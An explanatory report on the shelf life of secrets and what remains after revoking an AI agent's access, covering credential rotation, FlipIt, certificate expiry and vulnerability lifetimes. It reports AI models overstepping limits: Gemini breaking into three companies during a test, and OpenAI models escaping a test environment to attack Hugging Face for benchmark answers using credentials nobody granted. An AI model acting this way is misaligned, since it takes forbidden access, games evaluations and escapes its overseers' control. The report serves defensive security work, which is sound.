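# How long secrets stay useful, and what that means for revoking an AI agent's access

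## What a secret's shelf life is and how to calculate what remains

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads files, calls other software and carries out tasks for a person or an organisation with limited supervision. An administrator grants the agent the access it needs and can later withdraw it, much as with an employee's access. Withdrawing access stops the agent from reading anything more but doesn't remove the information it has already taken in. How much that matters depends on how long the information stays useful.

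An AI agent working across several departments of a company might, in a few weeks, read an access key to the company's cloud account, a report of an unpatched bug in a program the company runs, a plan to merge with a competitor, an employee's personnel file, and a hazardous technical method from the research department. If the company then withdraws the agent's access, the agent can no longer open these documents, but it may still hold their contents. The key could be useless within hours if someone replaces it. The bug may remain exploitable until the vendor's next release or well past it, and the merger plan may stay sensitive until the announcement. The personnel file and the method could still do damage in twenty years.

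A secret's *shelf life* is the time during which it stays useful to someone who holds it without permission. *Informational leverage* is what a holder can bring about, or threaten to bring about, because of something it knows. Someone holding a personnel file, for example, may get what they want by threatening to publish it. *Revocation* withdraws an agent's permission to read or act from now on, but does not erase what the agent has already read. *Residual leverage* is the informational leverage that remains after revocation. The *containment period* lasts from revocation until residual leverage falls below a level acceptable to the operator (whoever runs the agent and answers for it).

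Revocation has an old limit that has little to do with AI. 1Password's *Revoking access*, part of the password manager's security documentation, warns users that after they share a secret "the recipient cannot be forced to forget that secret". In its example, a team owner removes Tom from a shared vault of passwords and documents. The server stops sending Tom anything new. His copy of the program also receives an instruction to delete the vault's key and stored data, which a well-behaved program follows. Tom keeps anything he remembers or has copied elsewhere.

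*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what each kind of shutdown step does and doesn't establish. Revoking a token, the string of characters a service checks before letting the agent act, makes the issuer refuse that one token, but credentials the agent has already derived from it can keep working, and jobs another service has already accepted can keep running. Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to stop both, but effects that occurred before revocation remain. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and entitlements. Deprovisioning is more thorough, but it doesn't address what the agent already knows.

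Other fields have terms similar to shelf life. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *security life of data* as the period during which data need protection, which is the same period from the owner's point of view. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) uses "shelf life" for the characteristic time until a different value replaces a fact's current value in a database. Information can lose its use without becoming outdated in this sense, or the reverse. A merger plan loses most of its use on the day of the announcement, although every word in it may still be true. An employee's former address is out of date but can still help someone impersonate the employee.

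American trade-secret law has something close to a containment period. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute for the US states, lets a court forbid someone who misappropriated a trade secret from using it. The order should last as long as that person's "lead time" over honest competitors and no longer. The official comments, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes with the act, cite a case between two ski makers in which the longest suitable ban was the time the defendant would have needed to discover the secrets lawfully. An operator containing an agent is also waiting for an advantage to run out, but has to decide how much remaining advantage to tolerate and cannot assume that the agent will obey an order.

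### Five ways an item can end

An access key works only while the system that checks it accepts it, so the issuer can make the key useless at any time. *Rotation* means replacing a password, key or token so that the old one no longer works. Of the ways a secret can stop being useful, this is the only one whose date the party at risk can normally set alone. 1Password's advice to companies about departing staff relies on rotation. The company suspends the account, then changes every password and token the person could see. If the person was an owner or administrator, the company should assume they accessed every password in the vaults they could manage. If an agent's reading log has gaps, it makes sense to assume likewise that the agent read every secret it could access.

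Knowledge of a software bug stops being useful once someone fixes the bug. The company has to wait for the vendor to write and release a fix, and for each organisation that runs the program to install it, so the same knowledge can be useless against one organisation and fully useful against another. Security specialists call a vulnerability with no released fix a *zero-day*. A vendor can fix only the bugs it knows about, so how long a secret bug stays useful depends partly on *rediscovery*, when a second party finds it independently.

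The merger plan loses most of its usefulness when the merger is announced or the talks collapse. Before the announcement, a trader could use the plan to buy shares ahead of everyone else; afterwards, the price has already moved. The two companies' boards have the most control over the announcement date, but lenders and regulators can delay it, and even a date the boards have fixed may slip. The holder of the plan can't affect the date except by leaking the plan.

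A secret can also end by becoming public, for example through a leak. It doesn't have to reach the general public. According to the comments on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret ends once the principal people who could profit from it know it, so a method of casting metal that every foundry uses is not a trade secret even if nobody outside the trade has heard of it. Holders have little control over when a secret becomes public. Governments try to set the date, and the White House's *21st Century Government* describes an order under which no US record may stay classified indefinitely, with deadlines even for records exempt from automatic declassification at 25 years. But leaks can come sooner, and Swire (2015) argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years had become increasingly prone to leak.

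Publishing a secret ends only the uses that depended on other people not knowing it. Once the personnel file is published, nobody can threaten to publish it, but the employee has suffered the harm they feared, and strangers can still exploit the details. Publishing the hazardous method ends the holder's exclusive access by making the method available to everyone.

These two items may have no expiry date for anyone to control. A date of birth or a past diagnosis does not expire, and neither does the chemistry behind a method. The company can still act on the copies, or on what a holder can do with them.

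Most secrets can stop being useful in more than one of these ways, and they lose their use as soon as the first one happens. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that the merger talks end, in an announcement or in failure, and a 5% chance that the plan leaks. If the two are independent, the chance that the plan is still useful a month later is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. An operator who counts only the more likely of the two will overestimate how long the plan stays useful.

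### Survival curve, hazard and half-life

Few items stop being useful on a known date, so shelf life usually has to be expressed as a probability. The *survival curve*, S(t), is the chance that an item is still useful at time t after the holder learned it. The *hazard* is the chance that an item still useful now stops being useful in the next period. The *half-life* is the time it takes for half of a group of similar items to stop being useful.

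If 100 items of one kind each have a hazard of 20% a month, 80 are still useful after one month, 64 after two, and about 51 after three, so the half-life is a little over three months. Each month multiplies what is left by 0.8, so the share still useful after n months is 0.8ⁿ. This is exponential decay, in which the same fraction of the remainder is lost each month.

The same thing holds in continuous time. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out the general rule, in which survival falls exponentially in the area under the hazard curve:

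S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

Here λ is the hazard per unit of time. If λ is a constant k, the area is kt, the curve is S(t) = e^(−kt), and the half-life is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains that when the hazard is constant, the half-life is the median remaining life counted from any moment. An item that has already lasted two years therefore has the same median remaining life, about three months, as one the agent read this morning. The half-life is a poor guide to when an item is safe to forget about. The chance that an item is still useful takes 3.3 half-lives to fall to 10%, 6.6 to fall to 1%, and about ten to fall to one in a thousand. In the example, half the items expire in about three months, but it takes nearly 21 months for the share still useful to fall to 1%.

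Real collections of secrets tend to include items with different hazards, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose 50 of the 100 items have a hazard of 50% a month and the other 50 have a hazard of 2% a month.

| Months since learning | Fast items still useful | Slow items still useful | Total | Hazard over the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 26% |
| 1 | 25 | 49 | 74 | 18% |
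| 3 | 6 | 47 | 53 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 44 | 45 | 3% |
| 12 | 0 | 39 | 39 | 2% |

Half the collection is gone in under four months, but losing the next quarter takes about another two and a half years. The hazard of the whole collection fell from the average of the two rates towards the lower one because the short-lived items dropped out, not because any single item became more durable. Ord calls this winnowing. It is the main reason an old survivor in a mixed collection is likely to last, since its age is evidence that it is one of the long-lived items.

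Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, described this effect in air-conditioning failures across a fleet of jets. The pooled records seemed to show a falling hazard, but each airplane's hazard was constant.

The pattern is common in Karhade's data on stored facts. In facts drawn from 107 Wikipedia articles, the hazard of replacement fell with age in every group where replacements occurred. In simulated records of 1,163 patients, it fell in nine groups out of ten. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on a fixed schedule, so each dose is more likely than the previous one to be the last. The lifetimes of facts cannot stand in for the lifetimes of secrets. But a company's secrets are surely as varied as the entries in an encyclopedia, and some, like a merger with a signing date, also run on a schedule. For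 those, the hazard rises as the date approaches, and the date is more informative than any half-life.

A curve pooled across many secrets makes it hard to tell whether individual secrets become less likely to expire as they age or the short-lived ones are dropping out. Ord's work on AI agents ran into the same problem. In 2025 Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate as they work through long tasks, but by 2026 had concluded that the rate declines. Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a declining pooled rate can arise from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, provided the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao's remedy is to run the same task several times, which is impossible with secrets because each one ends only once. An operator can instead sort secrets by how they end before estimating anything, and fit a separate curve to each kind.

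Sometimes the operator does not know what kind of item it has. Ord works through an extreme case, in which the hazard is constant but equally likely to be any value from zero to a maximum K. After a while the survival curve comes close to 1/(Kt), which halves only when the elapsed time doubles. An item that has lasted one year has roughly even odds of lasting another, and one that has lasted ten years has roughly even odds of lasting ten more. This depends on hazards very near zero being possible. If every item has some minimum hazard, the curve eventually returns to exponential decay at that minimum rate.

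### Adding up what remains

After revocation an operator has a list of items with different curves, and needs to know whether the whole list has become tolerable. One way to keep track is to add the items up:

L(t) = Σ vᵢ·Sᵢ(t)·cᵢ(t)

L(t) is the residual leverage at time t after revocation. For each item i, v is the harm if the agent uses it, measured in any unit as long as the operator uses the same one for every item; S is the chance that the item is still useful; and c is the chance that the agent still has a usable copy. The formula was made up for this purpose as a bookkeeping device and does not come from the literature.

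S is measured from the moment the agent learned the item, which may be months before revocation. If the time between learning and revocation is a, the right entry for time t after revocation is S(a + t). If the operator has also checked that the item was still useful on the day of revocation, the entry becomes S(a + t)/S(a), because the item has already survived that long. With a constant hazard, the second expression reduces to S(t) and no longer depends on a.

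Revocation alone may not change c. Deleting the agent's notes, logs and stored memory should lower it, but labeling a record as no longer valid may not. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems for agents and found that none enforced such labels by default. Multiplying S by c assumes that the two chances are independent. They will not be if, say, the same administrator who forgets to rotate a key also forgets to delete the copies.

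L measures exposure rather than expected losses, because it doesn't estimate whether the agent would use what it knows. It also ignores how items combine. A bug that works only for someone already logged in has little value alone but a great deal alongside a working access key. The sum counts the two separately, so L is too low here. L can also be too high when two items give the same access and the second adds nothing.

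For all its crudeness, the sum has one property that does not depend on good estimates of v. Let item 1 have the lowest hazard, k₁, let any other item j have a higher one, kⱼ, and hold the chances of a surviving copy fixed. The ratio of their terms is

(vⱼcⱼ / v₁c₁) · e^(−(kⱼ − k₁)t),

and because kⱼ − k₁ is positive, the ratio shrinks to zero as t grows, however large vⱼ is.

So the longest-lived item eventually dominates the sum. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) applies the same arithmetic to interest rates. An economist who does not know which rate will hold in the distant future should average the discount factors, and the lowest rate eventually gets all the weight in that average.

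A two-item example shows how quickly a long-lived secret can come to account for most of the remaining harm. The first item has a harm of 100 and a half-life of one month, the second has a harm of 5 and a half-life of five years, and the agent keeps usable copies of both. On the day of revocation, the first item makes up 95% of the total. The two contribute equally after about four and a half months, and after a year the second makes up more than 99% of what is left. Making the first item ten times as harmful would delay the crossover by only about three and a half months.

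If the operator in this example accepts a residual leverage of 1, the first item alone would fall to that level in under seven months. The second needs more than eleven and a half years, so it sets the containment period for the pair. If nothing ends an item's usefulness, its S stays at 1 and its term never drops below v·c. If v·c is above the accepted level, containment has to continue until someone lowers c.

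## Passwords, keys and tokens, which the issuer can cancel

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is asking. It is the easiest kind of secret to contain because nobody has to find the agent's copies. But someone has to cancel the credential or set an expiry date, and companies often do neither.

An API key is a long random string that a program sends to a service to gain access. The service keeps a record of the key and checks each incoming request against it. If the record has an end date, the service automatically refuses the key after that date. The owner can also rotate the key by creating a new one, switching every program that depends on the old one to the new one, and then deleting the old record. Both keys work until the old record is deleted, so no program loses access if the rotation is only half finished. In an emergency, an administrator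 can delete the record immediately and accept that any program still using the key will break. Security staff call this revoking the key, which is different from revoking an agent's permission to read.

Many access tokens work without any such record. The issuer writes into the token who it is for, what it permits and when it expires, then signs it. A service that receives the token checks the signature against the issuer's public key, checks the expiry time, and allows the request if both are valid. This is fast because the service doesn't contact the issuer, but it also means the service doesn't learn of a cancellation. If an issuer grants a one-hour token at 10:00 and an administrator disables the agent's account at 10:05, the agent can't get another token, but the first one still works until 11:00.

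Services can close this gap by checking every request with the issuer or by keeping a list of cancelled tokens. Both add delay and another system that can fail, so issuers often rely on short lifetimes instead. Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, last 60 to 90 minutes by default.

An attacker can still do a lot of damage in an hour. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. The attacker used an application's account, to which Microsoft's cloud had issued five tokens. Replacing the application's secret after the first deletion would have kept the attacker from getting new tokens, but would not by itself have cancelled the five already issued.

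A holder can also use one credential to create others. In October 2026, intruders used stolen application credentials from ConnectWise, an IT software company, to reach its customers. In one customer's system they created new secrets that expire in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Replacing the stolen credential doesn't cancel secrets like these, so an operator has to search the logs for every key, account and permission the agent created, as well as the ones it read.

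### How long leaked credentials keep working

GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding exposed credentials, searches the public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and where possible checks whether the credentials it finds still work. In January 2026 it retested credentials leaked in the previous four years, and its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the share from each year that were still valid. The other columns in this table are calculated from those shares, assuming leaks were spread evenly over each year.

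| Year of leak | Still valid in January 2026 | Average age | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% | 0.5 years | 23% (from 100% at the leak) |
| 2024 | 70% | 1.5 years | 9% |
| 2023 | 66% | 2.5 years | 6% |
| 2022 | 64% | 3.5 years | 3% |

If the four groups are read as one survival curve, the rate at which credentials stop working falls steeply. Nearly a quarter stop working within about six months, a pace of roughly 40% a year, and after that the yearly loss is 9% or less. The likely cause is the winnowing Ord describes. GitGuardian emails people who publish a credential by mistake, and those who read the email and know how to replace the key probably do so early. The remaining credentials belong largely to people who missed the warning or are afraid to act on it. GitGuardian explains that a key may have been copied into build systems, several code repositories and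 other teams' software, and replacing it can break any of them.

However, the table compares four different groups of credentials. GitGuardian followed one of them over time, and its hazard fell less. Nearly 70% of the 2022 credentials still worked in January 2025, and a little over 64% did a year later. About 8% of the working credentials therefore stopped working during that year, compared with the 3% implied by the table. The figures differ because only 66% of the 2023 credentials still worked at an age when nearly 70% of the 2022 ones did, so newer leaks seem to stop working slightly sooner. The hazard probably does drop after the first months, but the best evidence for older credentials is a loss of about 8% a year. If that rate held, half of the credentials that had survived three years would still work about eight years later.

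These figures may not hold for keys that an AI agent has read. They cover credentials leaked on public GitHub, where GitGuardian could warn the owners. Nobody sends a warning when an agent reads a key inside a company, so such keys could last longer. But a company with a good log of what the agent read knows which keys to replace and can do so the same day. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem, and it can retest only the types of credential for which it has a working check.

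The 64% figure also applies only to credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022. When it examined 33,185 unique secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 computers, it could confirm only 3,760 (11%) as working. Many of the others may already have been invalid when the malware collected them, and some were of types that GitGuardian couldn't test. An operator who doesn't know whether a key in an old file ever worked should assume a probability much lower than 64%.

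GitGuardian also found collections of packaged software that companies had accidentally left open to the public. About 18% of these collections went offline within weeks, but in several cases the credentials inside them still worked afterwards. The owners had stopped anyone else from reading the credentials but had not cancelled them. An operator who revokes an agent's access without cancelling the credentials it could read makes the same omission.

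### How quickly a holder can use one

Someone who holds a secret can use it within minutes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to sign in, and then acted inside the organisations that owned them. In one case, an agent began taking data from a key vault, where a company stores its other credentials, five minutes after it started searching. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, adds that when a batch of the agent's requests failed, the agent had a corrected version working about 28 seconds later.

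Five minutes is one case, not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out, but other reported intrusions were nearly as fast. In one documented by the security company Sysdig, attackers went from an exposed cloud key to full administrator control in under ten minutes, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) mentions a case from Google in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes.

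Deleting the exposed file doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. GitGuardian's researchers hid nine credentials in a test repository and had an agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including one that had been deleted in the edit right after it was added. The model refused to use the credentials, so the experiment tested only whether the agent could find them.

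In May 2026, Google's Gemini went further and broke into three real companies during a security test run by the testing firm Irregular. A column in SC Media reports that Gemini used a working credential from a public code repository in two cases and guessed a password in the third. Google confirmed the incidents in September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini stopped once it was in and that all three companies had been told.

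OpenAI disclosed a similar problem after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. Mint reports that OpenAI's investigation found the models could identify and use publicly exposed credentials, and had accessed four accounts at four other services. Exposed credentials may not explain all four, because one of the services was reportedly Modal Labs, whose chief technology officer said a customer there had left an entry point that anyone could use without a credential.

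In both companies' cases, the models used credentials nobody had granted them. Cancelling every permission on an agent's list would have left those credentials working, and the people who could have cancelled them didn't know an agent had found them. OpenAI itself reportedly took almost a week to notice what its models were doing.

If nobody notices a theft, the thief can keep using the credential long after stealing it. An attacker tricked an AI agent at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, into revealing a key to a paid model and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the model credits at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Organisations don't always replace credentials even when they know about a theft. In May 2026 someone used credentials stolen from Microsoft to publish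 malicious software packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced them, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of its code repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

### How often to rotate when theft is invisible

If an owner can't tell when someone has stolen a key, the only defence is to replace it on a schedule. Replacing it too rarely leaves a thief with a working key, and replacing it too often wastes effort. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) makes this trade-off precise with a game of the same name, devised at the security company RSA.

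Two players, a defender and an attacker, compete for control of a resource such as a key. Either can move at any time, the defender by rotating the key and the attacker by stealing it, and whoever moves takes control immediately. Neither player can see the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each move carries a penalty, and a player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus their average penalty per unit of time.

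In the simplest version both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Let the defender rotate every *d* days and the attacker steal every *a* days, and suppose the defender is at least as fast. The chance that a theft falls between two given rotations is d/a. When one does, it comes at a random moment in the interval, so the attacker holds the key for half the interval on average. The attacker therefore controls the key for a fraction d/2a of the time. If a rotation costs *r* and a theft costs *s*, both measured in days of control, the scores are:

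Defender: 1 − d/2a − r/d

Attacker: d/2a − s/a = (d/2 − s)/a

Suppose a defender resets a key every d days, an attacker steals it every a days, and a theft is worthwhile only if the attacker keeps the key for more than s days. If d is less than 2s, the attacker can expect to keep the key for less than s days after each theft, so their score is negative however often they steal, and they do best to give up. If the attacker steals more often than the defender resets the key, the defender controls it for only a/(2d) of the time.

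Suppose that each rotation is as much of a burden to a company as half a day without control of its key, and that each theft takes as much effort as five days of control are worth to the attacker. If the company rotates the key every 90 days, the attacker does best by stealing it every 30 days, and controls it 83% of the time. (An attacker who can't see rotations has to steal without knowing whether the key has changed, and sometimes takes one they already have.) If the company rotates every nine days, the attacker can expect at most four and a half days of control from a theft, which isn't worth the effort, so the attacker stops stealing. The company then controls the key all the time, and rotation uses up about 6% of the key's value.

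Once the attacker has left, the company is tempted to rotate the key less often, so this outcome isn't quite stable. In equilibrium, the company rotates the key every ten days and the attacker steals it every 100 days, and neither gains by changing pace. The company controls the key 95% of the time and scores 90% after costs, while the attacker's gains and costs cancel out.

Real attackers usually know more than this. As van Dijk and colleagues note, someone who has stolen a password can check whether it still works by trying to log in. Such an attacker can steal again straight after each rotation and hold the key for nearly the whole interval. In the example, theft is then worthwhile unless the company rotates more often than every five days, half the previous limit. Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, showed that a program can learn to move immediately after a defender that moves at fixed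 intervals, without knowing the schedule in advance. If the intervals are random with a constant hazard, knowing the date of the last rotation gives the attacker no advantage, so there is a case for varying the dates.

The company also has to know how much effort a theft takes, which it seldom does. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) gives a method for a version of the game in which the attacker sees every rotation and the defender doesn't know how long thefts usually take. At each rotation, the defender learns whether and when a theft occurred since the last one. The method tries the longest intervals first, because a theft on day 12 of a 30-day interval also shows what would have happened with a rotation on day 10 or day 20. Over time the defender's losses approach those of the best fixed schedule. The method needs many observed thefts, which a large online service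 may have but a company with a few dozen important keys will not.

FlipIt also shows why the order of steps matters when containing an agent. If the agent can still read the place where the company keeps its new keys, it can steal the next one with almost no effort, and no practical rate of rotation will keep it out. Once it loses that access, a single rotation ends its use of the old key, provided it created no other way in. The operator should therefore stop the agent from reading new keys first, then rotate immediately, preferably in one automated step. The operator can also avoid the problem by having another program use the key on the agent's behalf without ever showing it to the agent.

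### Why scheduled password changes work badly

FlipIt assumes that a rotation completely restores the defender's control. That is true of a random, machine-generated key, but often untrue of a password that a person has to remember. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested the assumption in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts whose owners had to change them regularly. Their program took a user's earlier password and tried likely alterations, such as raising a number or swapping a letter for a symbol. For 17% of the accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on a live login page. When it could make unlimited guesses, as an attacker with a stolen file of scrambled passwords can, it broke 41% of the passwords within about three seconds each.

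So an old password can still be useful after the service has stopped accepting it. A revoked agent that has read an employee's old password still knows something about the next one, and if it has read several in sequence, it may know how the employee tends to change them. On the survival curve, the old password's S doesn't fall to zero on the day of the change.

In *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (2015), Chiasson and van Oorschot found that regular password changes bring a minor benefit at best against an attacker who has no old password and simply guesses. An attacker who makes as many guesses as there are possible passwords is certain to find one that never changes, and still has about a 63% chance of success if the user repeatedly switches to a new random password during the attack.

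NIST previously advised services against requiring periodic password changes, explaining in an FAQ that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and often just alter the old one. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST, 2025) now forbids services that follow the standard from requiring periodic changes, but makes them force a change when there is evidence of compromise. An agent reading a password without permission should count as such evidence. The employee should then let a password manager generate the replacement, so that the old password gives no clue to the new one.

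These objections don't apply to rotating machine keys, which don't depend on people's habits. The weakness of machine keys is that replacing them takes work and carries risk, and an expiry date set at the start forces owners to deal with that.

### Web certificates and automatic expiry

Web certificates are the largest example of credentials that must expire. A certificate is evidence that a website's private key belongs to that site, and browsers reject it after it expires. Someone with a copy of the private key can impersonate the site only while a certificate for that key is valid.

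GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public records of certificates. About 4.5% of the keys matched a trusted certificate. Half of these had a valid certificate at the time of the leak, but by September 2025 only 2,600 certificates were still valid. The owners contributed little to this drop. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. Most of the other certificates had probably expired, and the issuing authorities cancelled the rest after GitGuardian and Google contacted them. Leaked API keys often have no end date, and cancelling them depends on the same unresponsive owners.

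The maximum life of a certificate is now falling in stages. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted the schedule in April 2025:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Few organisations will want to replace certificates by hand every 47 days, so the schedule gives them a reason to automate the work. In FlipIt's terms, automation reduces the effort of the defender's move, which makes frequent rotation practical. A thief who copies a private key at a random point in the life of a 200-day certificate has an average of 100 days before it expires, compared with about 24 days for a 47-day certificate. The owner gets this benefit only by generating a new private key at each renewal, because a new certificate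 for the old key also renews the thief's access.

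## Software vulnerabilities, which end when others find or fix them

A company can cancel its own keys, but it usually has to wait for others to fix bugs in their software. An AI agent that has read an internal report of an unpatched bug can use that knowledge against a machine until someone installs the fix on it.

### From a secret bug to an installed fix

Someone who knows about a bug still needs an exploit to attack with it. An exploit is code that uses the bug, for example to read protected data or take over the machine. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn a bug into a working exploit. A bug report that includes a demonstration saves some of that work.

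If a second person finds the bug, the holder can still use it but no longer has it exclusively. Losing exclusivity matters a great deal to someone who wants to sell the bug, but very little to someone who wants to break in with it. A criminal who also finds the bug will probably keep quiet, while a researcher will probably tell the vendor.

Once the vendor knows about a bug, the holder can still use it but has to expect a fix. The finder customarily keeps the details secret for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that the vendor can release the fix first. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's effect on vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' bugs to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser had a shorter median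 of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outsiders.

Releasing a fix protects only the machines that install it and puts the rest at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model open only to selected partners, wrote browser exploits from public fixes within hours. After the release, whoever first knew about the vulnerability can still use it to get into any machine without the fix, but has no advantage over anyone else who studies the fix.

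Once a fix is released, the vulnerability remains usable on each machine until the fix is installed there. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier studies in which silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates, and a fix for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. Even an installed fix may not end the vulnerability, since about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in another study failed to remove it completely.

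### How long secret exploits lasted between 2002 and 2016

Researchers rarely see secret exploits. According to The Intercept (2017), earlier studies relied on manufactured data or on bugs that people submitted to vendors for a reward. Ablon and Bogart had records from a private firm, which they call BUSBY, covering 207 exploits for the products of 64 vendors. They wanted to help governments decide whether to keep the bugs they find secret or have them fixed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* examined how long a first finder has before the risk of rediscovery becomes intolerable. An operator who has revoked an agent's access worries instead about how long it will take for rediscovery to make the agent's knowledge useless.

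More than half of the bugs were still secret when the data ended. Leaving them out would have made the typical life look too short, so Ablon and Bogart used a standard method (Kaplan–Meier) that counts each of these bugs as secret up to the date it was last checked. A quarter of the exploits had become public within 1.51 years, and a quarter were still secret after 9.53 years. The mean was 6.9 years, with a range of 5.39 to 8.84. The range must describe uncertainty about the mean, because individual exploits varied far more.

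The mean comes from fitting a constant hazard, and the quartiles can be used to check the fit. With a mean of 6.9 years, the share still secret after t years is e^(−t/6.9), which falls to 75% after 2.0 years, 50% after 4.8 years and 25% after 9.6 years. The 9.6-year figure matches the data almost exactly, but the first quarter of the exploits became public about six months sooner than predicted. Until then, about 17% of the exploits still secret became public each year, compared with about 13% afterward. This could be a weak case of winnowing, or it could be chance.

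The study's best-known figure is that others find about 5.7% of a stock of secret bugs each year. That rate alone would give a mean life of about 17 years, but the mean life is 6.9 years, which implies that about 13.5% become public each year.

The difference comes largely from the method. In a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon explained that the calculation divides the 14 years into intervals. At the end of each interval, it measures the share of the stock that others have found and published, then removes those bugs before the next interval. The published rate is the median of these shares. A median does not show how high the shares were in the worst years, and they must have been much higher than the median, because the standard deviation was 6.8 percentage points. The stock at the end of each year also includes bugs that BUSBY had found only weeks earlier, which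 others had little time to find.

The estimate depends on the length of the interval. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, which compounds to only 3.4% a year, but treating the whole 14 years as one interval gives 40%. The two figures may also count different endings, since BUSBY itself made some of the bugs public. The survival curve is the better guide for an operator because it follows each bug from the day it was discovered.

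A bug can keep working after it becomes public or stop working without ever being published. Ablon and Bogart call some bugs "immortal" because the vendor no longer maintains the program and will never fix them. Others disappeared from new versions when programmers rewrote the code for unrelated reasons, but still worked on old versions. Neither the type of bug, the platform, nor whether the source code was open predicted a long life, although the sample was too small to rule out real differences. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, but they made up 4% of the collection.

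### Bugs that AI models found in Windows

BUSBY's records end before AI models could find such bugs. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from Microsoft's December 2025 release. The benchmark, DeepBinary, gives a model the compiled program and analysis tools, but no source code, internet access or hint of where to look. The model has to write a program that crashes Windows and explain the cause. An automated judge then repeats each crash on fresh machines and removes duplicates within each model's reports.

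The models found 248 bugs. The team then ran the same crash programs on the September 2026 version of Windows, which was nine months newer.

| What the bug could allow | Found | Still crashed Windows after nine months | Share | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code through network traffic or a disk image | 38 | 6 | 16% | 3.4 months |
| Raising a user's privileges | 26 | 4 | 15% | 3.3 months |
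| Disclosing information from memory | 114 | 50 | 44% | 7.6 months |
| Only crashing the machine | 70 | 50 | 71% | 18.5 months |
| All | 248 | 110 | 44% | 7.7 months |

The half-lives are not in the paper. They were calculated for this report as 9 × ln 2 / ln(found ÷ surviving) months, assuming a constant hazard. In the two most serious classes combined, 10 of the 64 bugs survived nine months, so the half-life was about 3.4 months. If the bugs had lasted as long as BUSBY's, about 90% would still have worked after nine months.

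The models searched for the bugs in September 2026, so the table shows how long these bugs would have stayed useful to someone who already knew them in December 2025. The table covers only two dates, so it can't show whether the hazard was constant, but the timing of Microsoft's fixes suggests it wasn't. Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in these components between January and September, 171 of them in the last three months. If the serious bugs in the table followed that timetable, about 50 of the 64 still worked at the end of June. Going from 50 to 10 in three months would be a half-life of less than six weeks. It is unclear whether Microsoft can keep up that pace, because it may have been clearing a backlog.

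Other features of the experiment make the half-lives uncertain:

- The sample contains only bugs that AI models can find, and a vendor with similar tools can find them too. Harder bugs probably last longer.
- A crash program can stop working while the bug remains. For 6 of the 54 serious bugs that no longer caused a crash, the update had blocked the route to the bug without repairing it. If all six are still usable by another route, the half-life for serious bugs rises to 4.5 months.
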